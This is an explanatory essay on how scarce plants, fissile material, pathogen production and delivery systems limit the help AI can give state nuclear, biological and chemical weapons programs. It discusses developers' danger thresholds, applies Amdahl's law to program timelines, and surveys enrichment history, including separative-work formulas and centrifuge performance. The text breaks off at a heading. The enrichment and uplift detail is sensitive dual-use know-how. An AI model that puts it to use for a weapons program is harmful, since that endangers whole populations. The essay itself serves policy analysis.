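# How physical and material limits bound AI help to state weapons programs

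## What counts as AI help to a state weapons program

A state weapons program is a government-run effort to develop, produce and field nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. These programs need specialized plants, dangerous materials, and people who know how to work with both, all of which are scarce. AI systems now supply some of that knowledge cheaply, but specialists disagree about how much that helps when the plants and materials are as scarce as before.

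Suppose a government has an excellent AI adviser but no enrichment plant. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that a bomb needs, and an enrichment plant raises the share. The adviser can explain the physics, check the engineers' calculations, draft a budget and find the error in last month's data, but the government still has no enriched uranium. One could say that the adviser has given no help that counts. One could also say that it has helped, because the plant may now open sooner, need a smaller staff or attract less notice. Much of the disagreement about AI and state programs arises because people mean different things by help.

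### Uplift, and why a state is not a novice

The usual term for AI help to a weapons program is uplift, which means how much more an actor can achieve with AI than with the other resources it already has. Uplift therefore depends on both the AI and the resources it is compared with. In a trial described in its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could search the internet, and another group could use Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group's plans an average score of 25% and the Claude group's 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times, although every participant still made critical errors.

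That figure measures uplift for people who would otherwise use a search engine. Staff at a government microbiology institute can ask colleagues with doctorates, so their uplift could be much smaller. They could also get uplift in work the trial didn't test, such as growing organisms, because the graders assessed only written plans.

A state already has most of what a novice lacks. It employs experts, runs laboratories and can fund work for years without results. It has legal cover because it licenses its own facilities, and if it has a civilian nuclear or vaccine industry, it also has ordinary reasons to buy equipment. A state therefore has less to learn from an AI system than a novice does, but is far more able to act on what it learns.

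*Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that draws on a survey of weapons specialists, reserves "uplift" for AI help to novices and uses "raising the ceiling" for help that improves an already skilled actor. The broader definition above covers both. The specialists interviewed for the study expected technically strong states to gain the most. Such states can pay for custom models, train them on proprietary or classified data, and employ people who notice when an answer is wrong. Many of the specialists remarked that an actor that needs AI for basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice.

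AI may offer only limited help, even to states. Weapons scientists solved many of the technical problems decades ago, and a slightly better solution may not justify building an AI system to find it. Bajema and Zarka also note that people who can build advanced AI systems rarely work in the same institution as people who understand warheads or pathogens.

### Stages, limits and kinds of help

Bajema and Zarka divide the path to a weapon into five stages:

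- **Research and development** creates the necessary knowledge and applies it to making materials, devices and processes.
- **Acquisition** brings in source materials, specialized equipment and production infrastructure.
- **Production** moves from pilot runs to quantity.
- **Weaponization** turns the produced material into a usable weapon, which can include design, assembly and testing.
- **Delivery** means developing or acquiring a reliable way to get the weapon to its target.

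A program has to master all five stages, so the later stages limit the value of help at an earlier one. The government with the AI adviser may finish its research early and then wait years for production. Production is then the bottleneck, the stage that limits the whole program, and speeding up other stages helps little.

The skeptical argument rests mostly on four material limits. A nuclear program must make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A biological program must grow and handle pathogens and keep them alive and effective until use. A chemical program must obtain precursors, the chemicals from which it makes an agent, which often have legitimate industrial uses. All three must also build and test a delivery system, such as a missile, aircraft or drone, that carries the weapon to its target and makes it take effect there.

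AI could help a weapons program without removing any of these limits. It could help the program build a usable weapon sooner, spend less money and use fewer skilled people, produce more material or weapons, or get further before outsiders notice. A neighboring country that counted on ten years of warning and got six would have a serious problem, even if AI produced none of the uranium.

### Where AI developers draw the line

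These distinctions matter in practice because AI companies have built some of them into their rules. A danger threshold is a defined level of capability at which a developer plans stronger safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers and tighter security against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Whether a model has reached the threshold depends on what counts toward it.

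Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its March 31, 2025 version, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower one concerned people with basic technical backgrounds. The upper one concerned substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic's examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, "substantially accelerating existing processes", and dramatically reducing technical barriers. Under the second example, a model could have met the threshold by saving a state enough time. Anthropic expected the upper threshold to require a higher standard of protection, which it had not yet specified.

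Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated February 24, 2026, removed the reference to states and the nuclear part. It has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The threshold for novel weapons covers significant help to threat actors ("for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams") in creating or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

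In a footnote to its Risk Report, Anthropic explained why it left nuclear weapons out. It wrote that knowledge can speed up chemical and biological development much more, whereas radiological and nuclear threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". The argument from material limits has therefore already shaped what a leading developer measures. Anthropic made the choice "for the time being" and said it was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks. The report also cites evidence that some secret weapons programs are operating despite the international bans, and compares the role AI could play in developing novel weapons to that of a team of world-class experts.

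Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons again on May 26, 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern", according to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team could use such a model to get from designing an agent to deploying it, instead of having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

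Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) keeps this threshold, and its footnotes clarify the terms. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs. A "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline excludes help from later models. The weapons in question could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

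Anthropic regards the May change as a clarification. Its safety document for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, adds that the company's earlier arguments for why models fell short would still hold. The new wording seems to go beyond clarification. It lowers the severity threshold from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, and probably raises the capability threshold from giving significant help to standing in for a leading specialist.

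For states, the change in capability matters more. A program that already employs such a specialist doesn't need a model to supply that expertise, and a model could shorten its schedule by years without meeting the threshold. A separate threshold in the policy covers AI that dramatically speeds up large, top-tier research teams in fields that include weapons development, and the safeguards Anthropic recommends at that point extend to users backed by "top-tier states". However, the company's evaluations for that threshold currently cover only AI research.

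OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) mentions no state programs in its biological and chemical thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. This last condition is unusual because it includes physical work.

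OpenAI's framework lists nuclear weapons only as a research category, an area that the company studies without a firm threshold. The category covers a model that could enable or "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected", so it addresses both time and concealment. Elsewhere, the framework treats a harm as new if nobody could previously have caused it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The framework therefore covers all four dimensions, but no single threshold combines them. It may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

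### Measuring expertise or measuring weapons

Whether a physical limit matters depends on what a threshold measures. In the earlier example of the adviser and the missing enrichment plant, the adviser reaches a threshold for expertise by doing the work of a leading enrichment engineer, even without the plant. If the threshold measures finished weapons, the missing plant is a reason to conclude that the adviser has not reached it, however good the advice becomes. A developer using that threshold can count every material limit as evidence of safety. Measuring expertise instead may lead a developer to restrict a model that brings nobody closer to a weapon, but the developer also gets its warning earlier, before someone finds a way past the material limit.

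Anthropic's wording since May 2026 mixes the two. It covers a whole path that ends in deployment, but the test is whether the model can replace a person. It also includes the premise that scarce expertise is currently the primary barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons, a claim that could not be made about uranium. Anyone who thinks the hard part is growing, stabilizing and dispersing an agent will want to dispute that premise, or at least ask how much of a specialist's value is hands-on skill.

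The available tests mostly measure expertise, however the threshold is worded, because evaluators can grade answers but cannot let anyone build the weapon. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that it was hard to infer from its results how much a model would help with a real project lasting months, partly because experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill gained through practice that written instructions do not fully convey. In one exercise, specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days probing whether Claude Opus 4.6 could help experts develop novel biological threats. They generally found it a useful "force multiplier for speed and breadth of research" that could not consistently produce new biological insights. Newer models are stronger, so the finding is dated as a measure of capability, but it shows how the threshold's wording affects the interpretation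 of a result. Greater speed would have been evidence of danger under the 2025 threshold, which included a clause on acceleration, but under the 2026 wording the same result mostly supports the conclusion that the model had not replaced a specialist.

### Why the industry's nuclear work turned to guarding material

The material limit also comes up in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), which is about protecting civilian nuclear sites and hardly touches weapons development. The paper, published on January 30, came out of workshops for AI and nuclear security experts that the Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held with the Vienna Center in 2025. The experts considered the most severe outcomes to be theft of material potentially usable in a nuclear device and sabotage that releases radiation. They worried that AI could piece together scattered public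 information about a facility, help plan an attack, or deceive the staff.

The Frontier Model Forum gave two reasons for focusing on the security of nuclear sites and material. First, private companies can study it without the deep nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information that weapons development research requires, which they mostly lack. Second, the main bottleneck for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge, so the Forum suggested that testing and strengthening the protection of facilities may deserve more attention than testing AI models.

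The bottleneck argument applies well to thieves and terrorists, who cannot make fissile material and must take it from someone who has made it. It applies only partly to states, because a government can build its own enrichment plant, though slowly and at great expense. The workshops did not address how much AI would shorten that effort. The argument about classified information does not apply to states at all. Secrecy limits what AI companies can find out about nuclear risk, but a government with a weapons program can train a model on its own secrets.

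## The argument that physical steps set the limit

A government that trains a model on its own secrets still has to build an enrichment plant. People who doubt that AI will do much for state programs start from that fact, and in its strongest form their argument goes like this:

1. A program has no usable weapon until it has completed every stage, from research to delivery.
2. Some stages consist of making, moving and testing physical things.
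3. Thinking cannot take the place of material, equipment or a test.
4. AI speeds up thinking, so the most it can save is the time a program would have spent thinking.

The argument applies even to a flawless AI adviser, because the physical work would remain the same. Someone who accepts the premises can therefore keep the conclusion as models improve. But the argument only limits how much AI can help, and that help can still be large.

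### How well the premises hold

The first premise follows from Bajema and Zarka's five stages, all of which a program has to master. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a proposal for testing models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, covers a similar sequence of stages. Its criteria run from acquiring resources to delivery, and include keeping the operation secret and how often users would succeed in both producing and deploying a weapon.

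A state can also buy or steal what it cannot make. It still needs the result of each stage, but a purchase or a theft may take months where production would take years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because growth speeds up only after machines have taken over nearly all of the links. He argues that weak links may also bring the risks forward, because an attacker needs to break only one, and his examples include hacking a virology laboratory. A weapons program that finds one badly guarded supplier to steal from can likewise avoid having to get every link right itself.

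The need for physical production is harder to dispute. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a US expert committee's assessment of AI tools trained on biological data, found that the tools helped most with ideas and design but did not necessarily lower the barriers to producing what they designed. The committee also pointed out that a biological threat becomes real only when someone produces the agent.

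Bajema and Zarka list the gaps between knowing how to make something and making it. A process that works in simulation may fail in an experiment, a good design may be impossible to manufacture at scale, and a team that knows how a process should work may be unable to run it in secret and on a deadline. There is similar evidence from outside weapons research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) notes that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take a person a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, because economists still had to do the rest of the work.

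Some of the remaining time goes to administration and training rather than to thinking or physical work. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes months lost to legal agreements between universities, slow hiring, visas and peer review, and the years it takes to train an independent scientist. A government can exempt its own program from many approvals, but it cannot produce trained specialists by decree, and secrecy adds further delays. Bajema and Zarka mention bureaucratic inertia as another reason a state might get little from AI.

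### A ten-year program in Amdahl's formula

The usual way to quantify this argument comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Designers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, so extra processors could multiply total output by at most five to seven. Amdahl's paper contains no equations, and the formula now called Amdahl's law is a later restatement.

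Applied to a weapons program, let f be the share of the critical path that consists of thinking, where the critical path is the chain of dependent steps that determines the earliest finishing date. Let s be how many times faster AI makes the thinking. Then:

speedup of the whole program = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks toward zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a hypothetical program needs ten years, four for thinking (f = 0.4) and six for physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the four years become 0.4 and the program takes 6.4 years, a speedup of about 1.6. With infinitely fast thinking, it would still take six years. The table gives the length of the same program for other values.

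| Share of thinking (f) | Thinking 2 times faster | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 years | 8.2 years | 8 years |
| 0.4 | 8 years | 6.4 years | 6 years |
| 0.6 | 7 years | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 6 years | 2.8 years | 2 years |

Doubling the speed of thinking saves half the time that faster thinking could ever save. In the example, going from ten times faster to a hundred times faster saves only about four more months, while cutting the physical work by a quarter would save a year and a half. Amdahl made the same point about computers, arguing that effort spent on the fast part is wasted unless the slow part improves nearly as much.

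The result depends heavily on f, and the 0.4 here is invented. Other uses of the formula have the same weakness. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds up commercial aviation, which gives a speedup of about 1.4, and calls the analysis simplistic. Anyone who says that AI can do little for a state program implies that f is small, which the formula can't show.

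Benjamin Jones's more flexible model treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with a parameter for how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. One setting corresponds to Amdahl's law, and an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields put the median field close to it. At that setting, if machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast.

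Amdahl's formula gives only 1.5 for a share of one third. Jones's model adds a second factor of 1.5 because the laboratory moves the money it saves on machine tasks to the tasks that still slow it down. A weapons program could do the same where money can buy what it lacks, such as construction crews or more technicians, but not where nobody will sell it the equipment.

In the model, the speedup also depends heavily on the range of tasks that AI can do. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress would be four times as fast, and if they took over 90%, 225 times as fast. Jones is describing research, which is only one stage of a weapons program, and he expects much smaller gains in fields that depend on experiments than in pure mathematics or software.

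### Fixed and movable limits

Amdahl's formula treats the physical share as unchangeable, and some of it is. A fixed limit is one set by physics or by the quantity of material, so knowledge cannot remove it. For example, once a plant's operators have chosen the enrichment levels of the uranium going in and coming out, physics sets the separative work (the standard measure of enrichment effort) needed for each kilogram.

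However, many of the limits people call physical are movable, meaning that better engineering, equipment or organization can loosen them. Examples include the number of machines in a plant, how often they break down, how many batches spoil, and how long builders take to finish a hall. The same step can have both fixed and movable limits. The separative work for a kilogram of product is fixed, but how many months it takes depends on how many machines are running and how well. Fixed limits are mostly amounts, while schedules depend on rates, which tend to be movable, so a skeptic who points to a fixed amount has not yet shown that the date is fixed.

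Amdahl was optimistic about bottlenecks in the long run. He wrote that engineers find it hard to foresee how they will overcome the next one, since any easy one would already have been removed, but that they had overcome all the earlier ones. The National Academies committee likewise thought that future automated laboratories might ease building and testing, the phases where it saw little help from AI design tools.

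Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains how a limit that is firm today can still move. In a factory that makes robots, for example, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Today's tools limit how much engineering effort the factory can use, but better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to run many tests at once, would raise that limit.

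This weakens the argument from physical steps but does not refute it, because a state must still do the physical work of obtaining the better tools before it can use them. Most movable limits will be effectively fixed over two years, but many may not be over fifteen.

### Failed runs, overlapping work and other complications

The value of f also varies between programs and over time. A team making its first attempt spends longer interpreting results than a team repeating a process it knows. AI also changes the share. In the ten-year example, it cuts thinking from 40% of the schedule to about 6%, after which even a very large improvement in models would barely shorten the schedule. Applying the old 40% to next year's model would overstate what that model adds.

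Failed runs are a bigger problem for the formula. When a production run fails because the staff misunderstood the process, a planner would record the months it occupied the plant as physical time, even though the cause was a lack of knowledge. Suppose that two of the six physical years in the example went to such failures, and that AI prevents half of them. The program then takes 5.4 years, less than the supposed minimum of six, because some of the time counted as physical was really lost to a lack of knowledge.

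How much time AI could save this way is uncertain. A participant in the forum discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* says that excellent choices of experiments can partly make up for slow ones, but that the slowest step can still hold up a complex process. AI researchers seem to agree about their own field. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The interviewers concluded that even with 900 times as much mental work, the computing power needed for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Experiments with organisms or heavy machinery are harder to repeat than these computational ones and may be dangerous.

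The National Academies committee also found that AI-aided design does not replace experimental validation. AI might spare a program many of the failures that come before a successful run, but the program still has to carry out that run. AI could also cause new failures if an inexperienced team acts on a confidently worded wrong answer.

Doing steps in parallel can either reduce or increase the time AI saves. If engineers can finish designing a weapon while builders are still working on the plant, the design is off the critical path, and finishing it a year earlier does not produce the weapon sooner. Shortening one chain of steps can also leave another as the longest. Suppose a missile project runs alongside the ten-year program and needs seven years. AI may cut the main chain to 6.4 years, but the state will still wait seven for a weapon it can deliver. On the other hand, better planning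 can overlap steps that a cautious manager would have taken one after another. A program that spends four years on a plant and then two on delivery tests could save up to two years by doing both at once, even if no physical step became faster.

Finally, a cap on speed does not necessarily limit other kinds of help. Gustafson (1988) made this point about the size of a job in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such work, but the researchers reported more than 1,000. They had enlarged the simulations to suit the machine, as people with a more powerful computer usually do, and the sequential part had not grown with the rest.

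A state could likewise keep its ten-year schedule and aim for more. The comparison is limited, because at Sandia the processors sped up the same work that grew. In a weapons program AI speeds up the thinking, so the state can easily examine more designs and more ways of organizing production. It gets more uranium only if better ideas raise a plant's output or the savings pay for more plants.

Amdahl's formula doesn't account for concealment, which can reduce the time other states have to respond even if no part of the work goes faster. If the program takes 6.4 years and its neighbors notice after one year, they have 5.4 years to respond. If AI helped the program stay hidden until the end of the fourth year, they would have 2.4 years.

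### What the specialists thought

Nobody can run the same weapons program both with and without AI, so much of the evidence on these questions is expert opinion. Over about a year, Bajema and Zarka reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, and sent out a survey of about 150 questions with rating scales and space for comments. They also held a workshop where people from government, academia and industry tried to forecast plausible near-term developments. The survey covered all five stages for each type of weapon, as well as operational planning and disinformation. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons.

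The respondents broadly agreed that AI can speed up or support many phases of weapons development. They saw AI, in the study's words, as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps actors who already have expertise and resources more than it helps others catch up. They expected the largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation, which mostly lie outside the slow physical stages. For nuclear weapons, they thought AI could help with simulation and perhaps with troubleshooting enrichment, but doubted that robotics and 3D printing would help much with the most specialized parts.

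This verdict supports the view that AI won't turn a country without the necessary plants into a nuclear power. It also undercuts the claim that AI does nothing for capable states, since those are the states whose programs AI is supposed to speed up.

The study's findings on physical production are also more mixed than its summary suggests. Respondents saw AI and automation as a major help in scaling up biological production, especially for well-resourced actors, but the study's table of trends rates the effect on scaling up as limited. The main text finds no significant reduction in the overall cost and risk of a nuclear program, but the appendix lists lower infrastructure and personnel costs among the forces driving AI's adoption in the nuclear field. According to the appendix, AI combined with other technologies could also shorten timelines and shrink a program's footprint. The cautious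 statements may describe the present and the others the coming decade. Even so, the differences make it hard to cite the study as an unqualified finding that physical barriers hold.

The larger weakness is that the survey measured what people believe. Bajema and Zarka reasonably defend this choice by noting that there are few historical cases or good datasets, but experts can also agree because they share assumptions. Bajema and Zarka deliberately favored people who advise or support government decision-makers, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. The samples were also small, and when 17 people answer a question, one changed answer moves the result by about six percentage points. The published appendix mostly describes the answers in phrases such as "most respondents", so readers cannot tell a narrow majority from a wide one.

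The survey also predates the newest AI models. Bajema and Zarka's study is dated September 2025, although the Vienna Center released it only on January 29, 2026, and newer models have since surpassed the ones respondents knew. The answers still have some value because the questions covered the next five to ten years, but people tend to base forecasts on the tools they already know. Bajema and Zarka's claim that AI cannot teach practical expertise already needs qualifying, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and can help users troubleshoot by video and audio as they work. Even if the judgment about physical barriers is sound, it needs testing against newer systems.

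### States that already own the plants

If plants and materials are the bottleneck, it least constrains states that already have them, such as those with enrichment plants for power reactors, vaccine factories or a large chemical industry. The argument from physical steps is therefore less reassuring about these states.

Suppose a second state faces the same ten-year program, but its civilian industry has already done four of the six years of physical work. Four of its remaining six years are thinking, so f is about 0.67. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the remaining time falls to 2.4 years. Both states save 3.6 years, but the first still needs 6.4. The second has cut its remaining time by 60% and could finish before its neighbors agree on a response.

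The opposing view is that such states have the least left to learn. In their table of nuclear trends, Bajema and Zarka see limited use for AI in advanced nuclear states, which have already optimized their designs. If the second state's experts had only half a year of thinking left, it would have 2.5 years to go, and AI would save it less than six months. A state that owns a plant can therefore gain a lot from AI, but only if it also has problems left to solve.

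The amount left to solve depends on the weapon. Existing methods already work for many traditional chemical agents, but biology is less settled. In Bajema and Zarka's table of biological trends, the greatest uplift goes to state programs designing novel agents and to scientists who lack weaponization knowledge. For nuclear weapons, the study suggests that newcomers may benefit more than established powers. The state most likely to gain a lot is therefore one with advanced civilian industry and good engineers but no weapons experience.

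A lack of data may limit how much AI can help that state. The table that lists limited use for advanced nuclear states lists the same for states without access to classified data. On this view, the governments that need help lack the design data, the best of which is held by those that need help least. But the objection applies mainly to weapon design. A newcomer with an enrichment plant already collects the operating data it would need to run the plant better.

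## Producing fissile material

The argument that physical steps limit AI's help is strongest for nuclear weapons. Mined uranium is not ready for use in a bomb, and states cannot lawfully buy bomb-ready uranium for weapons, so a state that wants some has to build an industry to make it. How much AI can help depends on how that industry works and on what held back the states that tried to build one.

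### The uranium and plutonium routes

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. A uranium bomb needs a much higher share of uranium-235, usually around 90%, while most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their small difference in mass. Most plants now use gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas very fast. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so a plant needs many.

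Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors make it. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates from the spent fuel. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so ordinary chemistry can separate them, but spent fuel is so radioactive that staff have to handle it by remote control from behind heavy shielding. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), a survey of how AI might be used to make nuclear material, singles out enrichment and reprocessing as the steps that matter most for the spread of weapons.

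Each route to fissile material has a fixed limit. The amount of plutonium in a reactor's fuel depends on how much energy the reactor has produced, so good planning cannot get a year's worth of plutonium from a month of operation. For uranium, the limit is the work needed to separate its isotopes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, counts material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium.

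### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The United States took both routes at once during the Second World War. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, breaks down what the project had spent by the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Millions of dollars at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% |
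| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants for making fissile material. The laboratory that designed the bombs accounted for 4%, and separate research spending for another 4%. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average cost of the first four devices at $5 billion each in 1996 prices. Further bombs would have cost far less, because nearly three-quarters of the money paid for building and equipping the sites rather than running them.

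Bomb theory was the easier part to learn. Wellerstein points out that physicists around the world knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas of enrichment well before Hiroshima. The official American account of 1945 could therefore discuss the physics freely, but it left out the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering. German scientists understood nearly as much, but Germany never came close to industrial production.

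These figures don't settle how much of a program is thinking, the share called f in Amdahl's formula. They measure spending rather than time, and some of the industrial spending went to backups. Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work, so the project built three enrichment plants that used different principles, as well as the plutonium works at Hanford. It also built heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors, then hardly used the heavy water. A state starting a program today can skip most of these backups because it's known which methods work. That knowledge is already in history books, so little of the saving would be due to AI.

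The know-how that the official account left out matters more here. A state can learn the principle of enrichment quickly but still take years to find out why its machines break. Part of that time is lost because the state lacks knowledge, as with failed production runs.

### Separative work

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts from a value function, where x is the share of uranium-235:

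V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The function is zero at an even mixture, where x is one half, and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. A plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste, and the separative work is the value it has added:

SWU = P·V(x of product) + W·V(x of waste) − F·V(x of feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. To make one kilogram of reactor fuel containing 4.5% uranium-235, with waste containing 0.25%, a plant needs about 9.2 kg of natural uranium and 6.9 SWU. If the waste contains 0.3% instead, the plant needs about 10.2 kg of uranium but only 6.2 SWU.

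The commonly published figure for turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium is about 5,000 SWU. As the reactor example shows, a state with plenty of natural uranium can lower this figure somewhat by wasting more uranium. AI cannot lower it for given concentrations, because the formula does not depend on the machines, staff or software.

The time enrichment takes depends on how much of the plant is running. Suppose a plant could do 5,000 SWU a year with every machine running, but breakdowns keep half of them idle at any time. One significant quantity then takes two years. If better maintenance keeps 80% of the machines running, it takes 15 months.

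Faster construction also saves time, but less than proportionally. Suppose builders add machines at a steady rate and reach the full 5,000 SWU a year after four years. If every machine runs from the day it arrives, the plant completes its first 5,000 SWU after about 2.8 years. Building twice as fast cuts that to two years, a saving of 29%. The saving is limited because the machines installed early do most of the enrichment in both cases, and faster construction does not increase each machine's output.

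AI could aid enrichment by helping a factory find the fault behind a run of bad parts, detecting from operating data that a machine is about to fail, or keeping a late delivery from holding up a whole enrichment hall. Real plants also waste some of their separative work, and better control could reduce that waste.

### From gaseous diffusion to centrifuges

The history of enrichment is the best argument against treating today's physical limits as permanent. The largest wartime plant, K-25 at Oak Ridge, used gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Standard industry figures put diffusion at roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU and modern centrifuges at about 50. At those rates, better engineering cut the electricity needed for one significant quantity about fiftyfold, from some 12.5 million kilowatt-hours to 250,000, without changing the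 separative work required.

Enrichment plants also shrank. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares the enrichment effort of the 1940s, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with the centrifuge plants that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build by the 1960s. Such a plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

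The K-25 plant of 1945 was huge because of the method it used to enrich uranium, not because enrichment always requires a plant that size. Within a generation, countries that were not superpowers could also enrich uranium.

Centrifuges then improved for decades. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, early European machines did 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 the best were approaching 100. The work needed to produce one significant quantity therefore fell from at least 5,000 machine-years to slightly more than 50.

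This trend does not show that AI will soon produce the next fifty-fold gain, because some ideas that work in a laboratory never become a useful plant. Acton writes in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its own laser enrichment program before the company in charge abandoned it in 1999. In 2003 the company also gave up on an Australian laser process as too expensive to commercialize, and went back to centrifuges. Better simulation might have exposed the problems earlier, which would have saved money but not produced a new enrichment method.

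Further cuts in electricity use may also matter less than earlier ones. If one generator can power an enrichment plant, electricity no longer stops a state from enriching uranium. Halving consumption again would make the plant slightly cheaper and perhaps harder to find, but it would not bring many new states within reach of a bomb. The main constraint is now making many reliable machines and keeping them running.

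### Kemp's argument, and the trouble with organizations

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in some twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he said that his team had also talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Kemp and his colleagues concluded that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools surpassed what centrifuges require.

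This weakens the case for relying on enrichment as a lasting physical barrier, because on Kemp's account most governments could get past it if they tried. It also leaves less for AI to add. If a middling industrial state could already build centrifuges in the 1980s, then most states without a bomb today are not held back by a lack of technical knowledge. Kemp's explanation is political. He believes that most capable states value their security and economic ties more than a weapon. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges and went no further.

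His one exception to this optimism about technical ability is that states must know how to run a research and development program. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held them back.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who reconstructed both programs from archives and interviews, studies that exception. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, which summarizes her book, Iraq almost succeeded and Libya did not come close. She traces the difference to state capacity. Both countries had personalist rulers who weakened the state to control it, but in different ways. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam Hussein fragmented Iraq's institutions, while Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's. Weak institutions make it hard for a ruler to oversee a complicated project and very burdensome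 to micromanage one.

#### Iraq before 1991

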